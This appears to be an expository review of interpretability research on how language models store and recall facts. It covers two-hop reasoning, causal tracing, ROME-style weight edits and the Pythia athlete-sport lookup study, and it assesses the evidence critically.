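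### The same fact in another language

Translating a prompt changes nearly all its tokens but not the fact it asks for. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) combined patching with the attention-blocking and extraction tests that Geva and colleagues had used on English prompts. In two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers played a prominent part, alongside attention, in extracting the answer at the end of the prompt, whereas Geva and colleagues had attributed this step mainly to attention in GPT-2 XL. The rate at which layers extracted the answer also varied by language.

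A model that recalls a fact less well outside English may still contain it. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), adding five worked examples in the prompt's language brought relation propagation and answer extraction closer to their English rates. The researchers then averaged the last token's state over many such prompts and added the average to new runs. Because this average mixes many facts, relations and languages, any correct answer it restores must come from knowledge the model already had.

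### What chaining two facts would predict

To complete "The country of the birthplace of Édith Piaf is", a model could first recall that Piaf was born in Paris and then recall that Paris is in France. Paris is called the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. But the model could also skip Paris and answer "France" because Piaf is a famous French singer.

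If the model chains the two facts, replacing its representation of Paris with one of London should change the answer to "United Kingdom". The natural place to patch is the end of "Piaf", the first position where both the singer's name and the word "birthplace" have appeared. The table gives the predictions for three donor phrases.

| Donor phrase | Predicted answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The birthplace of Adele | United Kingdom | Changes the bridge entity |
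| The city where Big Ben stands | United Kingdom | Changes it without naming a British singer |
| The birthplace of Charles Aznavour | France | Changes the singer but keeps Paris |

The first patch alone would be weak evidence, because a model that guesses from a singer's nationality would also switch to "United Kingdom". The third patch checks that inserting a state from another prompt does not by itself disrupt the answer. An experimenter should also vary the second step, for example by asking for a river instead of a country. The London state should then produce "Thames", which it could not do if it carried only a finished answer about countries.

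### When the first step comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-step queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In this example, the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a query if the model still answered it correctly without "Imagine" or without "the performer of".

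They looked for Lennon by inserting the state at the end of "Imagine" into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. The description named the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full query correctly. The bridge entity usually appeared in early layers, and the final answer appeared at the last token in later ones. At that token, MLP layers promoted the model's prediction more often than attention layers did, as in the multilingual models.

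Chaining would produce this order, but whether the bridge entity is present hardly distinguishes success from failure. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge entity in 46% of the queries that the model answered correctly and in 46% of those it got wrong, even though it could recall both facts separately. The bridge entity first appeared earlier in that model's correct cases, at layer 8.9 on average compared with 11.9 in failures, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

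Biran and colleagues suggest that the first step sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. They tested this with back-patching, which inserts a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token of the same prompt, so that more layers can process it. Back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the queries that had failed.

These percentages count a query as fixed if any combination of source and target layers worked. A model with 32 layers allows 496 such combinations, and the main results don't include a control that patches in unrelated states. Back-patching therefore shows that many failures are recoverable in principle, but some of the correct answers may be due to chance. The experiments also didn't replace Lennon with another performer to test whether the model would name that person's spouse.

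A vision model faces a similar two-step problem when it must identify someone in a picture before recalling a fact about them. *Too Late to Recall* gave the underlying language model the person's name as text and copied its MLP outputs into LLaVA-type vision models. This restored some of the lost performance and worked best with early layers. The copied outputs may already contain properties of the person, so copying them could supply the fact as well as the identity.

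### Moving states after fine-tuning

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied newly learned facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on biomedical facts, 1,000 at a time, then asked the models two kinds of question that the training had not included.

Chaining questions require the model to use two facts in sequence. For example, the model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and must then name a drug that targets genes expressed in the embryo. Intersection questions require the model to find what two subjects share. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drugs acitretin and propiolactone, and must then name a protein that carries both.

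Dai and colleagues then moved the state of the first entity in the question to an earlier or later layer, whereas back-patching only moves states to earlier layers. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B, which had memorised 99% of the single facts.

| Intervention | Chaining | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.126 | 0.815 |
| State from an unrelated question | 0.207 | 0.915 |
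| The model's own state, moved between layers | 0.404 | 0.969 |

The high intersection scores are poor evidence of reasoning. "ALB" is the answer to both training questions about the two drugs, so the model can answer correctly by recalling either fact and ignoring the other drug.

Patching in the unrelated state, which contains nothing about the question's entity, still produces 29% of the gain on chaining and 65% of the gain on intersection. Much of the improvement on intersection therefore doesn't depend on moving the right information. The patch may just disrupt a wrong answer that the model scored slightly above the right one.

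Choosing the best layer also inflates both patched scores. A patch at a very late layer changes almost nothing, so the best result for a question can rarely be worse than no patch. The inflation is larger for the model's own states, because Dai and colleagues tried them in all 784 pairs of source and target layers but inserted the unrelated state only at the layer it came from, which gives 28 options. If each patch had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time with 28 attempts and 54% of the time with 784. Real patches are far from independent, so this example exaggerates the problem, but a fair control would still give the unrelated state the same 784 attempts.

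Two other results make it less likely that luck explains the whole chaining gain. In Qwen2.5-7B, moving states at the entity gave an average score of 0.64, compared with 0.14 at a random token. In Qwen2.5-3B, states from the single-fact training question worked at much the same layer pairs as states from the chaining question (a correlation of 0.80), which suggests that the useful information was already present when the model recalled the single fact.

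Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the new fact in layers that its multi-step computation does not use. The best patches moved states into the middle layers from both late and early layers. The success of patches from early layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first step merely finishes too late. Biran and colleagues could not have found these patches because they only moved states from later layers to earlier ones.

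The strongest support comes from an experiment without patching. During fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues trained the entity's state at half depth to resemble its state at three-quarters depth, using the same relative depths for every model. This raised chaining accuracy from 0.096 to 0.187 in Qwen2.5-3B, while the same training on the tokens just before the entity did not help. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose only from 0.132 to 0.157, far below the 0.404 reached by choosing the best layers for each question.

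### What would count as factual reasoning

To show that a model reasons from facts, an experiment must establish that the model finds an intermediate result and uses it to reach the answer. The table compares the two studies against five requirements for such evidence.

| Requirement | Biran and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the intermediate result | Shown for many queries | Not tested directly |
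| Replacing that result changes the answer as predicted | Not tested | Not tested |
| The effect beats matched controls | No unrelated-state control in the main results | Control had fewer layer choices |
| The combination of facts is new to the model | Not guaranteed | Yes, by design |
| Shortcuts can't produce the answer | Partly filtered | Not for intersection |

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tests the first requirement by measuring how often internal recall of the bridge entity increases when the prompt changes to one that describes that entity indirectly. Decoding the bridge entity once isn't enough, because a model may represent many things related to a prompt.

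The second requirement is the most direct test of use, and Dai and colleagues' control could be adapted for it. They inserted an entity from another question and checked only whether the original answer came back. In the adapted test, a model that chains facts should give the answer that follows from the inserted entity, provided the entity fits the question. A matched control would insert a different entity with the same intermediate result, at the same token and with the same number of attempts, and should not change the answer. The experimenter should choose the layers on one set of questions and test them on another.

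Testing new combinations of facts matters because the final answer may have appeared in the model's training data, as it probably did for Piaf and France. When models learn two facts separately, they often fail to combine them unless they write out the intermediate step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests this may happen because the model learns to represent the bridge entity as an answer to produce, a form that may not work as the subject of another lookup.

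*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) separates two shortcuts, which resemble the cues behind heuristic recall of single facts. A model can give an answer that often occurs with the subject, whatever the relation, or one that often occurs with the relation, whatever the subject. Biran and colleagues deleted part of the question, which catches some of these cases but can miss an association that only takes effect when the whole question is present. For example, the word "birthplace" might strengthen the association between a singer's name and a country. Singers born outside the country they are known for make a harder test, such as Freddie Mercury, who is usually associated with Britain but was born in Zanzibar, now part of Tanzania.

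## Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested whether MLP weights store facts by editing one middle MLP layer with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). If an edit to that layer changes GPT-2 XL's output about where the Space Needle is, the layer seems likely to store the original fact. Hase and colleagues then checked whether edits work better where causal tracing effects are larger, and found almost no relationship.

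### Rewriting one weight matrix

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming state into a longer vector. The second, W, turns that vector into the layer's output. ROME treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the longer vector at the last subject token, which represents the subject. The value is the layer's output at that token, which is supposed to hold the subject's properties.

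To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes the subject's key, k*, by averaging over 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle".
2. It searches for a value, v*, that makes the model predict "Paris" when v* replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Needle remains a tower.
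3. It changes W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W(new) = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C records how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For any key k, the layer's output changes by

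W(new)k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction on the right is 1 when k is k*, so the output for the Space Needle is exactly the new value. For a key that has little in common with k*, the fraction is close to 0 and the output hardly changes.

### Why successful edits seemed to confirm the location

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new object was more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. Neighbouring subjects should keep the old object, and it remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did as well on the edited prompts, but the old object remained more probable for neighbouring subjects in only 40.4% of cases.

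They also moved the edit to different layers and tokens. On average, it worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, next to layer 17, where the MLP effect in tracing peaked. They took this agreement as confirmation that the MLP layers found by tracing store the facts.

If any middle MLP layer can store any fact equally well, as has been conjectured, an edit to layer 18 should succeed even if the original fact is in layer 14. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but the model may have stored it elsewhere.

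### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing for each of their 652 facts. For tracing, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and took the largest fraction restored at any token as the layer's tracing effect. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers, including layer 6, ROME's default for this model.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range edited by ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers. Some peaks fell in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The spread depends on the tracing window, because windows near either end of the model contain fewer layers. A late peak may also come from a token at the end of the prompt, since the measure uses whichever token has the largest effect.

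The main measure of edit success is the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(false, after) − P(false, before)) / (1 − P(false, before))

P(false) is the probability of the false answer the edit is meant to introduce. If an edit meant to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.90, the score is 0.89 / 0.99, or about 0.90.

If editing worked best where a fact is stored, facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 would have higher rewrite scores there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to all the layers together.

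| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edit layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer is less delicate than the 94.7% suggests, because most of that figure reflects one layer where the edit can't work. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, where the published errors imply an average close to 0. The architecture predicts this failure, because ROME writes its new value at the subject, and after the last layer no attention layer remains to carry it to the end of the prompt.

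The high scores elsewhere also leave little variation for tracing to predict, which makes the near-zero correlation weaker evidence. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures and methods that allow more variation. For paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. With constrained fine-tuning, which can change a layer's output at any token, the figures for the rewrite score were 75.6% and 75.8%. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, with tracing effects at the last subject token only, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs in a clean run.

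### When averages agree and individual facts don't

Meng and colleagues' averages could match even though tracing is little help in deciding how to edit a particular fact. In a hypothetical example, two facts have different traces, but an edit at a given layer works equally well for both.

| Layer | Tracing effect, fact A | Tracing effect, fact B | Average tracing effect | Edit success, both facts |
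|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The layers rank in the same order by average tracing effect and by edit success. But for fact B, editing layer 15, where its tracing effect peaks, would work less well than editing layer 5.

The regression with both predictors tests this. The layer variable already captures anything true of a layer on average, so the tracing effect can improve the prediction only by capturing differences between facts. The tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points. This result leaves open whether average traces can identify a good default layer for a model.

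### Making the edit more like the trace

Changing an answer to something false is a different task from restoring a correct one, so Hase and colleagues tried four more editing problems. They tested four methods on each: ROME, MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and constrained fine-tuning of five layers. The last column gives the largest improvement, across the four methods, from adding the tracing effect to a regression that already included the layer.

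| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Intact | Raise a chosen false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Raise the answer the model gives under noise | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Lower the true answer | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Raise the true answer | 1.1 points |
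| Fact Forcing | Noised | Raise the true answer | 3.2 points |

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is the closest to tracing because it also starts from a noised subject and tries to recover the right answer. It differs from Fact Amplification only in the noise, so the noise seems to partly restore the link. The tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, but only 0.4% with ROME.

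Even here, Hase and colleagues found that ignoring the traces and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better. Fact Erasure is perhaps the more surprising failure, because one would expect a fact's location to matter most when removing it.

### Explaining the missing link

One explanation is that tracing locates facts in the wrong place. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, gives some reason to suspect this for single facts. Its trace for the Eiffel Tower being in Paris pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and layer 12 with a prompt that began "You can find the".

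The first two prompts are identical up to "Tower", so in a clean run the model computes the same states there, and so retrieval at the subject can't have moved by four layers. The model may use the subject's state at different layers when it processes later words, or random noise may have shifted the peak. Either way, the peak of a single trace is a poor guide to which layer's weights store the fact.

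The editing results can't show that tracing is wrong, though, because edits succeed at nearly every layer and so don't identify where a fact is stored either. Checking tracing would require a model in which the fact's location is known. *LACUNA* (2026), a test bed for methods that remove knowledge from models, provides such a model by fixing which parameters will store some data before the model is trained on it. The paper points out that using another localisation method as the reference would be circular.

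Hase and colleagues prefer a second explanation, that tracing and editing address different problems. Tracing identifies which states carry information about the answer when the subject is noised, while editing depends on where a change to the weights would best alter the output. Fact Forcing supports this explanation, since the link strengthened when the two problems became more alike. But if the difference between the problems were the whole explanation, Fact Forcing should have restored much more than 3.2 points. Hase and colleagues also suspect deeper reasons.

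They also suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. ROME adds a strong signal for "Paris" at one layer, which outweighs whatever the other layers contribute about Seattle. The success of edits at layer 25 fits this explanation well, because only three layers remain to carry the new value to the end of the prompt. An edit that late probably works by a route the model seldom uses for recall.

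Alternatively, every layer may store part of every fact, so that any edit changes some of it. Hase and colleagues tested this with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Even for these facts, adding the tracing effect raised the variance explained only from 92.7% to 92.9%. This favours the overriding explanation, provided the traces are a fair guide to how widely a fact is spread across layers.

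The old fact may survive an edit. ROME replaces the edited layer's output for the subject's key, but it leaves the weights of all other layers unchanged. Even in the edited layer, the new weights are the original matrix plus an added one, as the formula in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows. Subtracting the added matrix would restore the old fact exactly. To test overriding directly, one would look for "Seattle" in the outputs of the unedited layers after the edit, which Hase and colleagues did not do.

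### Equally good edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be misleading evidence of where a behaviour is located. They study truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an older model based on Llama, by editing the outputs of attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 heads, then made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each selected head's output.

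The same kind of edit at 16 random heads did much worse and often had no noticeable effect, which suggested that the location mattered. Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimised directly for truthful answers. These worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer, but they often worked just as well at random heads.

Sixteen heads might give an optimiser enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the probes. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

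A single fact might be more localised than truthfulness, which is a general tendency. Still, the comparison applies directly to ROME, because its second step also optimises a vector until the model gives the desired answer. An edit at the traced layer has to be compared with equally well optimised edits at other layers, and Hase and colleagues found that most of those succeed too.

### What a ROME edit leaves unchanged

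Meng and colleagues note that even a successful ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what it predicts after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

The formula helps explain why, since the new value appears only when the layer receives a key similar to k*, and the model produces that key when it reads the subject's name. A prompt that describes the subject without naming it may never trigger the edit. After an edit that changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model can still answer "French" when the prompt identifies her only through one of her films. The edit also does not update related facts, so the model may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome in one sentence and in Paris in another.

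An edit can also change too much. Hase and colleagues measured whether edited models still assigned a similar probability to general descriptions of the subject. By this measure, later layers were generally better to edit, almost the reverse of the pattern for their other scores. The best layer to edit therefore depends partly on which side effects the experimenter counts.

Removing knowledge is a harder test still, because someone may try to extract the old fact in another way. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for editing the layers where the model looks a fact up, which it contrasts with the components that causal tracing selects for their effect on the output. Its hypothesis is that a fact left in the model's internal states could still be extracted.

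### Choosing layers in newer models

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether each fact needs its own edit layer. They used R-ROME, a revised version of ROME, on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma-3-12B. They tried every layer for each fact, kept the best, and compared the results with those from the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset and from a layer chosen by causal tracing. The table shows rewrite accuracy for three of the combinations.

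| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.942 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma-3-12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, was the hardest dataset for a fixed layer. On CounterFact, a fixed layer in Gemma did exactly as well as the best layer for each fact. The comparison also unfairly favours the first column, because its figures are the best of many attempts, chosen after the results were known.

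The layers that were good for editing were largely the same across datasets but differed between models. This fits the 2023 finding that, once the layer is known, an individual fact's trace adds almost nothing to predictions of edit success. It also suggests that average traces are a mediocre way to find a good layer, at least for WikiBio.

Datta and colleagues propose choosing the layer from gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the model's loss on an answer. For layer L, with gradients taken only over its weights, they add up over a sample of facts

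score(L) = Σ gradient(old answer) · gradient(new answer)

The score is high when the old and new answers require similar changes to the layer's weights. In GPT-2 XL, editing the layers chosen this way gave overall scores about 2% higher than editing layers chosen by tracing, averaged over datasets and editing methods. Tracing did better in one combination of dataset and method, and it clearly outperformed an older gradient method. It also did better than choosing layers at random, so average traces contain some useful information.

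The choice of layers to edit matters more in some models than in others. On a question-answering dataset, editing random layers gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.854 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.985 for the gradient method. In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.958 and 0.963, which leaves almost no room for any localisation method to do better than random choice.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that edits to the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream worked best at the last subject token and in early-to-middle layers. These layers overlapped with the ones identified by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

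Tracing does somewhat better in multimodal models. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0% in layers chosen for each input by a separate module. Tracing beat the last three layers by at most about four points, on one measure of generalisation, and scored more than two points worse on a measure of unwanted changes.

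*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. For speech, however, tracing identified the same layers at the first and last words of the subject, so the comparison was between positions. Hase and colleagues accept that average traces helped identify the last subject token as a good place for ROME to edit, but they object to using traces to choose the layer.

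Tracing may also help separate kinds of knowledge that need different edits. In GPT-J, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2 to 4, while specific instances of it peaked in layers 13 to 15. Its method therefore edits separate groups of layers. Crediting tracing with any improvement would require comparing these groups with others of the same size.

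Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at an editing toolkit's default layer. That is reasonable if the best layer depends mainly on the model, as Datta and colleagues found, but their evidence comes from factual edits and may not apply to moral ones.

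## Locating a lookup and explaining it: athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind investigated where and how Pythia-2.8B, a model with 32 layers, recalls one narrow kind of fact, the sport that an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup to five early MLP layers at the end of the athlete's name, but could not work out how those layers turn a name into a sport.

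### Narrowing the lookup to five layers

Each prompt gave one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They note that some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, it would be right about 333 times, although the 50% threshold should exclude many of these guesses.

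They first looked for the components that write the answer at the last token of the prompt. For a prompt about Tim Duncan (basketball), they might replace one component's output with its output for George Brett (baseball), but only where that output feeds directly into the final scores, and measure the logit difference between the two sports. Few components mattered, and the attention heads among them mostly attended to the last token of the name. The most important head, in layer 16, also supplied much of what the next five heads read. The state at the end of the name therefore had to contain the sport already.

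The team then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones. They used the weights of the layer-16 head (counting layers from 0) to build a linear readout that scores the three sports directly from the state at the last name token. They also removed the text before the name and replaced the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 upwards with their averages.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
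|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| Linear readout in place of everything from layer 16 | 98% |
| Also without earlier text or later attention, read after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, read after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

The full model scores 100% because of how the team chose the athletes, so the other scores show how well each version reproduces the model's answers. Knocking out attention layer 0 or 1, by contrast, was catastrophic. These two layers bring the earlier parts of the name to its last token. When a name has only two tokens, a sum of two fixed vectors can stand in for them, which leaves

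sport = readout(MLP layers 2 to 6(first-name vector + last-name vector))

This version was right for about 86% of the athletes with two-token names.

The lookup is at the same token as in the 2022 map, but it is in the first fifth of the model, whereas the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL was about a third of the way up. Patching alone might also have placed the lookup later in Pythia. The layer-16 head's output depended strongly on MLP layers 8, 11 and 13, although the readout could already identify most sports after layer 6. The Google DeepMind team suspects that these later layers amplify a sport that earlier layers have already looked up. If so, a large patching effect can come from amplification as well as lookup.

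The subject swaps also hid some of what the early layers do. MLP layer 1 seems to help later heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete, but swapping one athlete for another leaves that information unchanged, so patching doesn't reveal its effect.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The five MLP layers receive a sum of two name vectors, which creates a problem. Any linear rule for scoring basketball would satisfy

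score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

A rule that scores both basketball players highly must therefore also score at least one of the names with swapped surnames highly. To avoid this, the layers need to respond to the combination of first name and surname, as an AND gate would.

The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons combine an athlete's names and look up the facts in one step. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, is active only when both are present. Each neuron would take the names directly as input and output every fact the model stores about the athlete. Each neuron would serve several athletes, and the right sport would come from summing the outputs of many neurons. The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions of this hypothesis.

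| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The five layers work independently | Replace what one layer passes to another with its average | Performance fell significantly, especially for connections from layer 2 |
| The same neurons serve every fact about an athlete | Knock out each neuron in turn and compare the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan | Almost no correlation, except between two facts that were both years |
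| The neurons that write the sport also combine the names | Measure how much of the combining happens in these neurons | About 23% for the median athlete |

For the third test, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its parts would predict:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither name)

E is the neuron's average activation. The excess is positive for an AND gate, as is the interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate for patches. Since most of the excess was already present in the input to the neurons that write the sport, earlier layers must have done most of the combining.

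All three tests count against the one-step hypothesis, at least in its simple form, though each has a weakness. Later layers may depend on a fixed contribution from layer 2, the nine facts concern one athlete, and the third test involved many subjective choices.

The second hypothesis was that the model first scrambles each full name into a vector unrelated to any other name's, as a hash function does, and then looks up the result. Pure scrambling would leave no information about the sport in the early layers, so a readout trained there should score at chance, about 33%. Such a readout scored about 50% on new names even before the first of the five layers. Its accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, with a noticeable increase between layers 4 and 5. Scrambling should also treat famous and unknown names alike, but the early MLP layers had larger outputs for famous ones.

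One result supported a weaker version. The team compared the average MLP output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. They scaled the distance so that 0 means the layer treats a name as a simple sum of its parts, and 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the originals than random unknown names are. Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, but only 0.2 to 0.4 after the team shuffled the layers' weights. Training has evidently made the layers better at separating names that share a part. This doesn't show that separating names is their main function, and the team found the weaker version extremely hard to disprove.

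One neuron in layer 5 did have a partly understandable role. It tends to be more active for baseball players, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. Some of its input already points towards baseball, so it partly amplifies an earlier answer, but it still distinguished baseball players fairly well without that part of the input. It also responded to seemingly unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links". Explaining this neuron completely would still leave tens of thousands of others unexplained.

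### Four levels of claim

The athlete study helps separate four claims that are easy to confuse. Each needs its own kind of experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that would support it | MLP layers 2 to 6 in Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The component matters | Patch it or knock it out, and compare with a matched control | Supported by cutting connections and by simplifying the model |
| It carries certain information | Read the information out on new examples, then change only that information and check the answer | Supported: the sport is readable after layer 6, and a later head reads it |
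| It performs a certain operation | Replace it with a stated rule, and test cases where rival rules disagree | Not established |
| The operation accounts for behaviour on new inputs | Fix the rule in advance and predict the model's answers to new names and prompts | Not testable without a rule |

The team explained the rest of the circuit better. Their rule for how attention assembles a two-token name is to add two vectors, and their rule for how the layer-16 head extracts the sport is to apply a linear map. When they replaced either component with its rule, the model still gave mostly the same answers.

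New inputs are a harder test even for these rules, because Nanda and colleagues developed and tested them on the same athletes and a single prompt format. They cite a then-unpublished finding that the heads still extract the sport when the prompt asks for something else about the athlete. The extraction rule seems to hold for those prompts, but explaining the model's answers would also require knowing how other components supply the requested attribute and outweigh the sport.

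A rule for the lookup would have to predict the model's mistakes too. An invented athlete called Michael Duncan has no correct sport, but the model will still assign one sport the highest probability, and a good account of the five layers should predict which.

### Can memorisation have a simpler explanation?

The Google DeepMind team argues that there may be no such rule. They define pure memorisation as a task where known cases help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't reveal Donovan Mitchell's.

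When a network can generalise, its intermediate states may represent useful features that many cases share. An image classifier can detect edges, for instance, because edges help identify many objects. In pure memorisation, no shared property of the inputs helps determine the answer, so a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge can be described only by listing its output for every athlete. The five MLP layers add up thousands of these lists, and training has adjusted the lists so that their total favours the right sport. On this view, the shortest description of what the layers do is the table of athletes and their sports.

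The team accepts that their own task isn't pure memorisation. The readout's 50% accuracy on new names before the lookup shows that parts of a name give some information about the sport, and a name's cultural origin may also help. Cues like these produce heuristic recall, and the model might represent them in a way researchers could interpret. But the team doubts that they could account for most of the model's accuracy.

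A stronger objection is that the argument is more about what the network has memorised than how it retrieves it. The contents of a telephone directory have no short description, but alphabetical order explains how to find any entry. A network could also store arbitrary facts in an orderly way, such as by using one neuron per athlete. The team considered that arrangement inefficient and saw no reason why training should favour an arrangement that people can understand. They also suggested that the neurons might act as many weak classifiers whose outputs add up, but they knew of no efficient way to search through hypotheses of this kind.

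Nanda and colleagues also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and found them no easier to interpret than Pythia. This supports the argument only weakly, because they did not publish the details. According to a reader who corresponded with them, they left the experiments out because all the results were negative.

They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a black box that turns a name into a useful representation, and studying how later layers use that representation. In a later comment on the series, Nanda calls the results "fairly negative" but says this is one of the studies of factual recall he trusts most. Both judgements are reasonable because the study located the lookup unusually carefully.

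### Attempts since 2023

The more recent *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found a similar circuit in a diffusion model. Restoring the first attention layer recovered 0.238 of the effect, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.781, and restoring both recovered 0.943. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, so the MLP layers evidently work together, but these results don't show what they compute.

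*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) comes closer to the one-neuron-per-athlete arrangement. It reports "entity cells", individual neurons in early MLP layers that respond consistently to one person or thing, even when the name is misspelled or in another language. In Qwen2.5, multiplying such a neuron's activation by a negative number greatly reduced recall of facts about that entity, while recall for control entities stayed near normal. Activating the neuron at a placeholder word could also let the model recall facts about the entity, and activating the wrong neuron worked less well.

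The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models tested. The Pythia result is also evidence against entity cells, because a neuron that identified Michael Jordan should have mattered for all nine facts about him. Even in Qwen2.5, an entity cell would explain how the model recognises the subject but not how it then retrieves the sport.

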